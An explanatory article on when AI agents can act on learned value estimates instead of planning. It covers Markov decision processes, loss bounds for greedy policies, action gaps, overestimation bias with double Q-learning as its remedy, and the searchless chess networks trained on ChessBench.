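# When AI agents can rely on learned shortcuts instead of planning

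## What a learned shortcut is

An AI agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions. Most agents of practical interest make a long series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next, as a chess program's move helps determine the position it faces on its next turn. Such an agent can plan, which means using a model of its environment to compute where possible courses of action would lead before taking one. It can also take a learned shortcut, which means acting on something it learned earlier without working through the consequences. The shortcut may use a stored estimate of how good each option is or a trained rule that maps situations directly to actions.

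Shortcuts are fast, and for many tasks nothing else is fast enough. But their estimates are learned from limited experience, and can be badly wrong in situations the agent has rarely encountered.

### Decisions in sequence

The usual mathematical description of such problems is the Markov decision process. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999) explain it in *Decision-Theoretic Planning* with an office robot that fetches coffee, delivers mail and tidies a lab. A state $s$ describes the system at one moment, including where the robot is, whether it is carrying coffee and whether mail is waiting. In each state the agent picks an action $a$. The transition probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that the next state is $s'$. For example, a robot that tries to enter the next room might succeed 90% of the time and otherwise stay where it is. The reward $r(s, a)$ is a number that scores the step.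 "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state contains everything about the past that matters for predicting the future. If this assumption fails, the designer can include more of the past in the state, but this creates many more states.

The agent's aim is the total reward over time, in which a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of each further step:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots$$

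One can read $1 - \gamma$ as the chance that the process stops at any given step, for instance because the robot breaks down. Discounting keeps infinite sums finite, but it also gives less weight to distant harm. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a loss of 1,000 fifty steps ahead counts as a loss of about 5 now. Boutilier and colleagues advise checking that discounting suits the problem.

A policy $\pi$ is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the total discounted reward to expect from state $s$ when the agent follows $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the total to expect when it first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Stars mark the values under the best possible policy, and these satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, which the mathematician Richard Bellman published in 1957:

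$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states it may lead to. The value of a state is the value of its best action, $V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a)$.

The greedy action is the one with the highest value under the agent's current estimate. If the estimate equals $Q^*$, the greedy action is optimal, because a correct action value already includes all expected future reward. The agent can then choose well just by comparing the values of its available actions.

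For a small problem, a computer can find those numbers exactly. It starts from any guess and repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to every state until the values settle. The work in each pass grows with the square of the number of states, which doubles with each yes-or-no feature, so twenty features make more than a million states. Beyond that scale, an agent has to search forward from its current state, estimate the values, or combine the two.

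### A bridge and a road

Suppose a delivery robot stands at a fork. The bridge costs 1 unit of energy. Four times in five the robot crosses freely and the delivery, one step later, pays 11; one time in five a crowd holds it up and the late delivery pays 6. The road costs 2 and always ends in a delivery that pays 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the true action values are

$$Q^*(\text{bridge}) = -1 + 0.9\,(0.8 \times 11 + 0.2 \times 6) = 8$$

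$$Q^*(\text{road}) = -2 + 0.9 \times 10 = 7$$

The robot does not have these figures. It estimates the values as 7.2 for the bridge and 7.6 for the road, so the greedy action is the road, and the robot loses 1 unit of expected reward. The bridge estimate is 0.8 too low and the road estimate is 0.6 too high. Each error is smaller than the action gap, the difference of 1 between the values of the best and second-best actions. But the errors are in opposite directions and add up to 1.4, which is enough to reverse the order. The next section covers how large a loss a given error can cause.

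To avoid the mistake, a search would have had to compute the two lines above by listing the three possible outcomes, assigning each a probability, adding up the costs and payments, and comparing the totals. It would also have needed a roughly accurate model. If the model had put the chance of a crowd above 42%, the search would have chosen the road too.

This tree is tiny because the task ends after two steps. In a longer task every branch divides again, and the search must stop at some lookahead depth, the number of future steps it works through before it falls back on a value estimate. The depth can change which action looks best. In one version of the office problem, the robot with two steps left should pick up the mail, because mail delivery always succeeds. With three steps left it should fetch the coffee, because coffee delivery works only 30% of the time but earns three times the reward,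 and there is now time for a second try. Searching all the way to the end is rarely possible. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) recounts Claude Shannon's estimate that chess has about $10^{120}$ lines of play. So practical planners nearly always use a learned or hand-made estimate somewhere, and planning and shortcuts differ in degree.

### Where the estimates come from

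Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that build estimates and policies from experienced rewards. One of its basic rules, Q-learning, needs no model of the environment. After each step the agent moves its estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards what the step revealed:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

Suppose the robot at the fork keeps learning with $\alpha = 0.1$, and its estimates for the final delivery are exact. It takes the road each time, and the road's estimate falls from 7.6 towards 7. After eleven trips it is below the bridge's estimate of 7.2, so the robot tries the bridge. If the bridge's estimate had started at 6.8, the road's would always have stayed higher, and the robot would never have tried the bridge or discovered its error. To avoid this, learning agents explore, meaning they sometimes take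 actions they rate lower. Many agents in use do not learn, because their developers freeze the estimates after training. A robot with frozen estimates would keep taking the road and lose 1 unit on every visit to the fork.

The experience can come from several sources, each with different gaps. In self-play, a program plays against itself and can generate unlimited games, but only where someone has the rules or a good simulator. A fast network can also learn to imitate the choices of a stronger planner that uses slow search, including its mistakes. Logged data are records of what people or older systems did. Rawat describes a pricing project at the online retailer Tmall that began with the logged decisions of pricing specialists, because no accurate simulator of the market existed. Logs can have poor coverage, meaning that they leave out situations the new agent will meet or actions it will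 choose. A language model learns in pretraining to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Much of that text records people making decisions, so the model learns a policy of sorts, even though the training included no reward for the eventual task. An agent that carries out the first action such a model produces is also using a learned shortcut.

Learned evaluation is almost as old as computer game-playing. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that a program could learn to play better than its author after 8 to 10 hours of machine-playing time. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting boards with a weighted sum of features such as piece advantage. It adjusted the weights so that its score for the current board moved closer to the score carried back from the later boards, which meant that search supplied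 the training target for the estimate. Rawat relates that after later training on master games, the learned score without lookahead ranked the masters' move first or second 64% of the time, and that with lookahead the program followed the masters much more often. Samuel acknowledged in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that the program still could not outplay checkers masters. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, traced the use of board games as a testing ground back to Shannon and Samuel. His backgammon program, TD-Gammon, trained a neural network by self-play, and a version that had trained on 1.5 million games and used a shallow search came close to parity with a former world champion. In 2015, deep Q-networks used a single network design to learn 49 Atari video games from the screen image and exceeded human-level performance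 on 29 of them, choosing moves by the learned estimate alone. Games that needed long plans or gave rare rewards remained hard for them. AlphaGo and AlphaZero, the best-known game programs of those years, used the learned estimate within a search again.

### What "reliable" can mean

People who call a shortcut reliable may have different standards in mind. If the standard is average performance, measured by expected value, the bridge is better, 8 to 7. If the standard is the worst case, the road is better, because it never yields less than 7, while a crowded crossing yields only $-1 + 0.9 \times 6 = 4.4$. The robot's mistake is then the correct choice. Boutilier and colleagues mention one standard in between, which is to reach a goal with sufficient probability while avoiding disastrous states with near certainty.

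A learned shortcut can also be judged by how well it performs in the situations that the agent's own actions lead to. These may differ from the situations in the training data, so an estimate with a small average error over a large data set can still have a large error in the states the agent reaches. The agent can also perform poorly when its estimates are correct under their own assumptions. In a standard exercise that Rawat reviews, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff and occasionally takes a random step. Q-learning learns the shortest path, along the edge, because its values assume the best action at every later step. The agent's random steps sometimes take it over the cliff. A related method called SARSA estimates the value of the agent's actual behaviour, including the random steps, and settles on a path further from the edge.

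The appropriate standard depends on the stakes. A decision is high-stakes if it is irreversible in a way that matters, or if the harm it could cause is out of proportion to how often that harm occurs. In the theory, the precise counterpart of irreversibility is a closed set, a group of states that the agent never leaves once inside. Finishing a delivery is irreversible in this sense but harmless. Entering a closed set is harmful when it rules out most of the remaining reward, because no later decision can then correct the error.

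To illustrate disproportionate harm, suppose the bridge also collapses once in 10,000 crossings, with a penalty of 20,000. That lowers its true value by about 2, to 6, which makes the road the better choice even on average. A robot trained on 1,000 crossings would have about a 90% chance of never having seen a collapse. Its estimate would then look well supported but leave out the risk that makes the road better.

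### A first hypothesis from human expertise

Psychologists studied a version of this problem well before AI agents were common. Daniel Kahneman had long demonstrated errors of intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein had studied experts, such as firefighting commanders, whose intuitions served them well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they set out to map their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that expert intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular, with stable relationships between the cues a person can observe and what happens next. The person must also have had enough opportunity to learn those relationships through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

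A task can be regular even when its individual outcomes are uncertain. Poker qualifies, because players get better at spotting favourable bets with practice even though they lose some hands. Picking individual stocks is not regular enough to qualify. The conditions are also linked. Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable. Feedback can also mislead when the decision-maker's own actions produce it. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had intuitions about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked these intuitions by feeling the patients' tongues with unwashed hands, which spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

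For AI agents, the hypothesis would be that a learned shortcut is reliable when the transition probabilities and rewards stay stable, the state description includes the cues that matter, and the agent has tried the relevant actions often enough to see their results. Checkers easily meets all three conditions. The robot that never crosses the bridge doesn't meet the third, because it gets no feedback on crossing. The robot that crossed a thousand times without a collapse doesn't meet it either, because it has had no feedback on collapses.

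Their account is only a starting point, because the evidence concerns people. A program can play far more practice games than any person could, which helps with the second condition. But they consider noticing that a case is abnormal to be part of real expertise, and we can't assume that a trained network does this. Confidence is a poor substitute for that ability, since the two psychologists found that a person's feeling of certainty is not a dependable sign of being right. Klein's fire commanders also relied on more than recognition. They usually considered a single option, but they imagined carrying it out before giving the order, so even this celebrated example of intuition included a short search.

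Researchers and engineers have reached four conclusions about when an agent may rely on a shortcut. Some would let a well-trained agent act on its estimate alone. Others would use the estimate inside a search. A third group would allow the shortcut only within verified limits, and use a slower method or a person outside them. A fourth would have the agent decide each time whether planning is worthwhile. They disagree largely about whether more search corrects a wrong estimate, whether estimates hold up when conditions change, and whether anyone can find the rare failures before deployment.

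## How an error in the estimate becomes a bad decision

The delivery robot lost 1 unit by taking the wrong turn at the fork. In a longer task it would reach many forks, and a wrong turn at one could take it to forks where its estimates are worse. All four views on shortcuts start with the same mathematics for how such losses add up.

### The greedy-policy bound

Singh and Yee (1994) proved in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* that small errors in a value estimate cannot lead to arbitrarily bad performance. Their result slightly tightens an earlier one by Bertsekas.

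Let $\hat V$ be an estimate of the optimal state value $V^*$, and suppose it is nowhere wrong by more than $\varepsilon$. In each state, the greedy policy $\hat\pi$ adds up the immediate reward of each action and the discounted average of $\hat V$ over the next states, then picks the action with the highest total. Its loss in state $s$ is $L(s) = V^*(s) - V^{\hat\pi}(s)$. The theorem is that in every state

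$$L(s) \le \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

To prove it, take the state $z$ with the largest loss. Let $a$ be the best action there and $b$ the greedy one. Since the agent picked $b$, its estimated total was at least as high:

$$r(z,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid z,a)\,\hat V(s') \;\le\; r(z,b) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid z,b)\,\hat V(s')$$

Now replace $\hat V$ with $V^*$ on both sides. Each next-state value changes by at most $\varepsilon$, which discounting reduces to $\gamma\varepsilon$. In the worst case the left side rises by that amount and the right side falls by it, so

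$$Q^*(z,a) - Q^*(z,b) \le 2\gamma\varepsilon$$

This is the most that one greedy choice can cost if the agent acts perfectly afterwards. But the agent goes on using the same faulty estimate, so its later losses have to be added:

$$L(z) = \bigl[Q^*(z,a) - Q^*(z,b)\bigr] + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid z,b)\, L(s')$$

No state has a larger loss than $z$, so the average on the right is at most $L(z)$. That gives $L(z) \le 2\gamma\varepsilon + \gamma L(z)$. Moving $\gamma L(z)$ to the left and dividing by $1-\gamma$ completes the proof.

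With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 0.18 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 1.98 for 0.99. The possible loss is eleven times larger, even though the estimate is equally accurate. The increase comes mostly from the factor $1/(1-\gamma) = 1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots$, known as the effective horizon. The horizon is 10 steps at 0.9 and 100 steps at 0.99, and the agent can make a new mistake at each step.

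An agent that stores action values doesn't need a model to find the greedy action. If its action values are all off by at most $\varepsilon$, Singh and Yee's bound becomes $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or 0.20 and 2.00 in the two examples. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots, 2020) shows that searching further ahead with an accurate model lowers the bound.

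### A robot that never leaves the corridor

A very simple task can come close to the bound. Suppose a robot stands in a corridor where every step costs 0.0197. At any time it can move, free of charge, to a dock where it will never pay anything again. The best policy is to leave at once, so the true value of both places is 0. The discount factor is 0.99, and the robot's frozen estimates are 0.01 for the corridor and −0.01 for the dock. It compares

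$$\text{stay: } -0.0197 + 0.99 \times 0.01 = -0.0098$$

$$\text{leave: } 0 + 0.99 \times (-0.01) = -0.0099$$

and stays. At the next step it faces the same figures and stays again. Over an effective horizon of 100 steps it loses 1.97, against a bound of 1.98.

Unrolling the last equation of the proof gives an exact formula for the loss of any policy, in which $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the states the agent visits and the actions it takes:

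$$V^*(s_0) - V^{\hat\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \bigl[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\bigr]$$

Each bracket is the value the agent loses at that step, and it is zero whenever the agent picks a best action. The total loss therefore depends on how often the agent makes mistakes in the states it visits and how much value each mistake loses.

### What the bound leaves out

Singh and Yee acknowledge that nobody can compute $\varepsilon$ in practice, because that requires knowing $V^*$. A measurable substitute is the Bellman error, $\delta$, which is the largest change in any state's estimated value when the Bellman equation is applied once to the estimate in every state. Hauskrecht (2000), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, gives the standard result that the estimate lies within $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ of $V^*$. After this substitution,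 the bound on the loss depends on the square of the effective horizon. With $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is 1.8 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 198 for 0.99. The second figure is no use if the rewards are around 1. In a large problem, a developer can also check only a sample of states. Rawat warns that reinforcement learning can settle on a suboptimal policy without any diagnostic sign.

A policy can also fail completely while its measured loss stays small. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal fifty steps away. With a discount factor of 0.9, that reward is worth about 0.005 at the start, so a policy that never reaches the goal loses only that much. Singh and Yee advise designers to choose rewards and discount factors so that small numerical errors can't produce such a policy. Their bound covers only expected reward, but a later paper, *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in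 Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks*, extends the analysis to tasks where a policy is judged by its worst-case outcome.

### Why agents often do better than the bound

Practitioners had noticed that agents often perform almost perfectly while their value estimates are still far off. Farahmand explained this in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (2011). A greedy agent uses its estimates only to rank actions, so an error does no harm unless it changes which action comes first. Suppose all action values in a state are within $\varepsilon$ of the truth and the action gap is larger than $2\varepsilon$. Then for the best action $a^*$ and any other action $b$,

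$$\hat Q(s,a^*) \ge Q^*(s,a^*) - \varepsilon > Q^*(s,b) + \varepsilon \ge \hat Q(s,b)$$

and the greedy action is optimal. At the fork, where the gap is 1, any errors below 0.5 would have left the robot on the bridge. Errors that all actions share cancel out completely. If the robot overestimated both routes by 100, it would still choose correctly, and van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) make the same point in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*.

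If the gap is smaller than $2\varepsilon$, the agent may choose the wrong action, but it then loses less than $2\varepsilon$. Suppose the gaps in a task are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. Only 2% of states have a gap below 0.02, and the agent loses at most 0.02 by choosing wrongly in one of them. If it visits all states equally often, its average loss per step is at most 0.0004. The general bound is based on a loss of 0.02 at every step, which is fifty times larger.

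Farahmand's theorem generalises this argument. If the share of states with a gap below $t$ grows no faster than $t^{\zeta}$, the limit on the loss is proportional to $\varepsilon^{1+\zeta}$. With $\zeta = 1$, as in the example, halving the error cuts the limit to a quarter. He showed the effect on a chain of 500 states with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.95$, computing the values by repeated passes of the Bellman equation. After $k$ passes, the largest error had shrunk in proportion to $\gamma^k$, but the loss had shrunk roughly as $\gamma^{1.85k}$. At those rates, fifty passes reduce the error by a factor of 13 and the loss by a factor of about 115.

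The theorem applies only when there are two actions to choose from. It also weights states by how often the optimal policy visits them, then multiplies the result by a factor for how much more often another policy might visit the same states. If another policy can reach states that the optimal policy never enters, this factor can be infinite, in which case the theorem gives no guarantee.

Designers can also try to widen the gaps between actions' learned values, so that the same estimation error is less likely to change the choice. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) introduces learning rules that do this while preserving the best action.

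### One step in a thousand

Small gaps are common and usually harmless. A robot crossing an open floor can drift slightly left or right and arrive at almost the same time. But a task made up mostly of such steps can still depend on a single decision.

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 decisions during a delivery. In 999 of them it is steering across open floor, where a wrong choice reduces its total reward by 0.001. In the other it is passing a stairwell, and driving in reduces the reward by 100. Without discounting, a robot that gets half of the steering decisions wrong but avoids the stairwell loses about 0.5. A robot that steers perfectly across the open floor but drives into the stairwell loses 100, yet it would rank higher on accuracy because it chose the best action 99.9% of the time.

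Under the gap rule, no error below 50 can reverse a gap of 100. But the robot may have seen so few stairwells in training that an error of 50 is possible. A large gap protects the agent from errors of ordinary size, but errors at rare decisions may be larger.

Small action gaps can also cause problems. In the corridor the gap is only 0.0197 because it measures the loss from a single mistake followed by perfect play, but the robot repeats that mistake at every step.

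### Average error and largest error

The bound depends on the largest error anywhere, but training usually minimises the average error. For example, an agent with a deep Q-network stores its recent experience, draws small batches from it and adjusts the network to reduce the average squared difference between its predictions and their targets (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025, *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited*).

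A low average error can hide a very large error in a single state. Suppose an estimate is exact in all but one of a million states, and 10 too high in that one. The root-mean-square error over all states is 0.01, as in the earlier examples. But the largest error is 10, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the bound rises from 1.98 to 1,980. The agent may also visit the faulty state far more often than once in a million steps, because greedy choice favours overestimated states. From any nearby state, the agent will head for it if doing so loses less reward than the error adds to the estimate. If the agent can stay there, it may spend most of its time in that state.

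Even a perfect fit to the training data can leave large errors elsewhere. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver fitted polynomial curves to exact values at a set of sampled states. A more flexible curve passed through every sample, which a less flexible one could not do, but it was less accurate in the states between them.

Farahmand also proved a version of his theorem for average error. When few states have small gaps, reducing the average error still lowers the limit on the loss more than proportionally, but less than reducing the largest error does. With mean squared error and $\zeta = 1$, the limit is proportional to the root-mean-square error raised to the power 4/3, compared with a power of 2 for the largest error. The limit also includes the factor for differences between the states the agent visits and those the optimal policy visits, so a developer needs to know where the data came from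 as well as how well the estimate fits them.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

An agent that picks the highest of several uncertain estimates will tend to pick one that is too high, even if each estimate is right on average. In auctions, this effect is called the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an item's worth is likely to win it.

Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the estimate for each is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, independently of the other. The higher estimate is −1 only if both are too low, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it is 1. The higher estimate therefore averages 0.5, although the estimate for each action averages 0.

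Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how far the highest estimate exceeds the true value when $n$ equally good actions have independent errors spread uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. On average, it is too high by $\varepsilon(n-1)/(n+1)$, which is half of $\varepsilon$ for three actions and 82% of it for ten.

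For errors that follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1, let $\Phi(x)$ be the chance that one error is below $x$ and $\varphi(x)$ the corresponding density. All ten errors are below $x$ with probability $\Phi(x)^{10}$. The density of the largest error is the derivative of that expression, and its average is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \cdot 10\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{9}\,dx \approx 1.54$$

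The figure is 0.56 with two actions and 2.51 with a hundred. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver showed that overestimation doesn't require independent errors. If ten equally good actions have estimates that average to the true value with a mean squared error of 1, the highest estimate must exceed the true value by at least 1/3, whatever the pattern of errors.

If ten actions are equally good, it doesn't matter which one the agent chooses. But suppose one action is worth 1 and the agent knows this exactly, while the other nine are worth 0 and their estimates have independent normal errors with variance 1. About 79% of the time, at least one of those nine estimates will exceed 1, and a greedy agent will choose one of the actions it knows least about and get 0 instead of 1.

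The bias also spreads through learning. Each Q-learning update uses the highest estimate in the next state, so an inflated value there raises the values of the states before it. Van Hasselt demonstrated this with roulette in *Double Q-learning* (2010). The learner could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all with an expected loss of about 5 cents, or walk away, which paid nothing. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, Q-learning with a standard learning rate valued every bet at between \$22.63 and \$22.67. A different learning-rate schedule lowered the estimates to about \$9.60, but a greedy agent would keep betting with either set of estimates.

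The same thing happens in larger systems. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver tested deep Q-networks on Atari games and compared the estimated values with the rewards the trained agents actually collected. The games were deterministic and the networks flexible, which should have kept errors small, but the estimates were consistently too high, sometimes vastly. In two games with extreme overestimates, the agent's scores fell when the overestimation began.

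Thrun and Schwartz expected the bias to be largest in tasks such as fine-grained navigation, where many actions are about equally good, and smaller in games with few good moves. They also linked it to the horizon. If the only reward is at a goal, values have to rise with each step toward it, and a large enough bias can reverse that order. Under assumptions they described as a worst case, they calculated that Q-learning would be expected to fail on a 60-step path with five actions per state and a goal worth 1 if the estimation error exceeded about 0.009. In their simulated robot task, even the most successful method failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above.

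### Double estimation and its limits

Van Hasselt's remedy is to learn two sets of estimates from separate experience, using one to pick the action and the other to estimate its value. An error that made an action look good in the first set does not affect the second, so choosing the action no longer inflates its value. For the ten equally good actions, the average error falls from 1.54 to 0. In the roulette experiment, double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster than Q-learning.

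But the method can underestimate a state's value. In the example with one action worth 1 and nine worth 0, the good action has the highest estimate in the first set only 21% of the time, so the second set gives an average value of 0.21 for a state whose best action is worth 1. A single set would give about 1.55. Van Hasselt proved that double estimation is too low on average whenever a worse action might be picked, and he called it an incomplete solution. It also doesn't improve the choice in this example, where the agent still picks a worse action 79% of the time. It helps through learning, because the values that spread back to earlier states are less inflated.

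Double DQN, the version that became standard for deep networks, only partly separates choosing an action from valuing it. It uses the current network to choose the action and an older copy of it to estimate the action's value, so the two can share errors. It still reduced overestimation and improved scores on several Atari games. Nagarajan and colleagues returned to the original idea and trained two value functions, each learning from the other's evaluations. This reduced overestimation further and gave better overall results than Double DQN across 57 games.

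Overestimation remains a problem in recent agents. In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined TD-MPC2, which controls simulated robots by planning a few steps ahead and then relying on a learned value estimate. The estimate was off by 15% for a simple hopping robot with 4 control dimensions and by 2,159% for a running humanoid with 61. They trace much of this error to how the agent collects data. The planner avoids some of the states that the estimate overrates, so the agent never experiences the outcomes that would correct it. The error can then mislead the agent when it starts from a different state. A second set of estimates can't fix this if neither set has data from the avoided states.

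### When a greedy choice is safe

The exact formula for the loss implies that an agent can act greedily without losing much only if its estimate is accurate where gaps are small, or at least where small gaps recur. Accuracy matters less where the gap is wide, as long as the error there is less than half the gap. A developer who can collect only limited extra data should therefore collect it in states where the top actions have similar estimates and a wrong choice would be repeated. The developer may miss some of these states, because the search relies on the estimates themselves and a badly wrong estimate can make a close decision look clear.

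The effective horizon should also be short, so that fewer mistakes add up. Lowering the discount factor $\gamma$ shortens this horizon, but too low a value gives distant rewards almost no weight. For a five-step path with five actions and errors of up to 0.1, Thrun and Schwartz calculated a workable range of about 0.52 to 0.91. If a task depends on consequences a hundred steps ahead, lowering $\gamma$ doesn't remove that dependence.

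Finally, mistakes should be recoverable. If the robot can undo any wrong turn with a loss of about 1 unit, then no single wrong turn can set it back much more than that, even if the estimate behind it was wrong by 10. The loss from driving into a stairwell has no such limit. But recovery only helps if the agent then acts differently. The robot in the corridor stayed there because of its estimates, even though it could have left at any step without loss.

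## The case for acting on the estimate alone

If a greedy agent does well when its estimate is accurate, a developer can try to make the estimate so accurate that planning adds little. A planner normally works out each situation afresh and then discards the work. The developer can instead run it on an enormous number of situations, record its answers, and train a network to predict them. If the answers follow patterns that the network can learn, the network will give answers similar to the planner's in situations that the planner never analysed. Researchers call this amortized planning, because the developer does the planning once, during training, and all later decisions reuse the results.

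The main advantage of acting on the estimate alone is that each decision takes a fixed amount of computation. A chess position has roughly 30 legal moves, so there are about 810,000 possible sequences of four moves, and a search has to examine or rule out all of them. However complicated the position is, a network needs only 30 evaluations if it scores each move separately, or one if it outputs a policy. In the strongest version of this view, a large enough network trained on enough planner output learns most of what planning would find.

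The best-known proponents of acting on the estimate alone are Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues. Their 2024 paper, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, showed that a transformer, the type of network used in language models, can learn a good approximation of a chess program's search and play strongly without searching. But they also said that perfect distillation, in which the network would match the program completely, is still beyond reach.

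### ChessBench

Ruoss and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, extracted about 530 million different positions from 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess. For every legal move in each position, the chess program Stockfish 16 searched for 50 milliseconds and estimated the player's chance of winning. These 15.3 billion estimates, called action values, would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years to produce. The researchers called the data set ChessBench and trained networks with up to 270 million parameters on it.

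The network receives a position $s$ and a move $a$. It divides the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal intervals and outputs a probability that Stockfish's estimate falls in each one. The average gives an action value, in which $z_k$ is the win percentage for interval $k$:

$$\hat Q(s,a) = \sum_{k=1}^{128} z_k\, P_\theta(z_k \mid s,a)$$

The agent computes this number for each legal move and plays the move that scores highest. It doesn't work through the opponent's replies, and it keeps no record of what it was trying to do on the previous turn.

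Ruoss and colleagues tested the agent on 10,000 chess puzzles, each with a correct sequence of moves. The largest network solved 95.4% of them, although only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in training, so memorising positions can't explain this result.

Each pair of programs also played 400 games in a tournament. The Elo system rates players by their results, and a 400-point lead predicts a score of about 91%. The table includes AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same approach. Both learned by self-play and can play with or without search.

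| Agent | Searches during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved | Time per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChessBench network, 9 million parameters | No | 2025 | 88.9% | 15 ms |
| ChessBench network, 136 million | No | 2259 | 94.5% | 32 ms |
| ChessBench network, 270 million | No | 2299 | 95.4% | 57 ms |
| AlphaZero, value network | No | 1992 | 82.0% | 127 ms |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% | 293 ms |
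| Leela, policy network | No | 2292 | 88.6% | 4 ms |
| Leela, value network | No | 2418 | 95.9% | 117 ms |
| Leela, 400 simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% | 116 ms |
| Stockfish 16, the teacher | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% | 1,525 ms |

The largest ChessBench network is rated 412 points below its teacher, so it should score about 9% in games between them. Their puzzle results are much closer. The network also solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search but was rated 171 points lower, perhaps because a game gives it many more chances to make a mistake.

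Leela is a more direct test of what search adds, because the same program plays with and without it. Its value network is the strongest searchless agent in the table, but a search of 400 simulations raises its rating by 440 points. The search didn't take longer in this test, because the searchless version evaluated every legal move separately. The argument from speed is stronger for Leela's policy network, which matched the largest ChessBench network in about 4 milliseconds. Ruoss and colleagues caution that the programs differ in training and inputs, so only comparisons among their own networks isolate a single cause.

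In those comparisons, larger networks did better only with enough data. With 10,000 training games, networks of 7 million parameters or more overfitted, learning details of the training positions that didn't carry over to new ones. With 100,000 games the problem disappeared, and larger networks generally solved more puzzles. Depth also mattered among networks with the same number of parameters. One with 2 layers solved 54.7% of a smaller puzzle set and one with 16 layers solved 81.3%, but 32 layers brought no further gain. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that extra layers may let a transformer do the repeated computation that search involves.

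The choice of what to predict made a large difference too. When trained on equal amounts of data, networks that predicted Stockfish's values rated about 250 points higher than a network that imitated only its chosen move. The chosen move alone doesn't show how good the alternatives were.

It is unclear whether still larger networks would close the gap to Stockfish. *CHSM8* (2026), a study of a chess transformer that follows instructions about playing style, includes a separate test of the ChessBench networks against Stockfish. In that test, the 136-million-parameter network rated 2584 and the 270-million-parameter network rated 2505, so doubling the size did not improve the rating.

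### Why one agent has two ratings

On Lichess, the largest ChessBench network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people but only 2299 against other programs. (The researchers used the second figure to set the scale of their tournament, which is why it also appears in the table.)

They offer several possible explanations for the agent's lower rating against programs. People often resign when they are losing badly, while programs play on and give the agent more chances to spoil a won game. People on Lichess also rarely play programs, so the two groups' ratings are largely separate, and the same rating may mean different strengths. Finally, programs are better at punishing tactical mistakes. Strong players who reviewed the agent's games described an aggressive style with frequent sacrifices, and most of its losses to programs each came from a single tactical blunder.

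The last explanation has a counterpart in the theory, where the opponent is part of the environment and the true value of a move depends on who has to answer it. An unsound sacrifice may be a good bet against a person who will probably miss the refutation, but it loses against a program that finds it. The size of the error in the agent's estimate therefore depends on the opponent.

Sceptics also dispute the label "grandmaster level", which Ruoss and colleagues based on their agent's rating against people. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer "master", because online ratings run well above those from games played in person. They add that nobody has tested these networks at slow time controls, which give a person more time to calculate but don't help the network. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a newer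 Leela network, playing without search, won 5–0 against a player rated above 2100, well below the 2500 required for the grandmaster title. Ruoss and colleagues limit their claim to human opponents and acknowledge that people might find weaknesses by playing the agent repeatedly, as researchers have done with Go programs.

### Won games that the agent fails to win

The ChessBench agents sometimes reach an overwhelming position and then fail to finish the game. In one example, the smallest network could force checkmate in three moves but chose a line that took five. Both lines win, so both had a value of 100%. Because the agent starts afresh each turn, it may keep switching between winning lines. This prolongs the game, and the agent may eventually draw or make a losing mistake.

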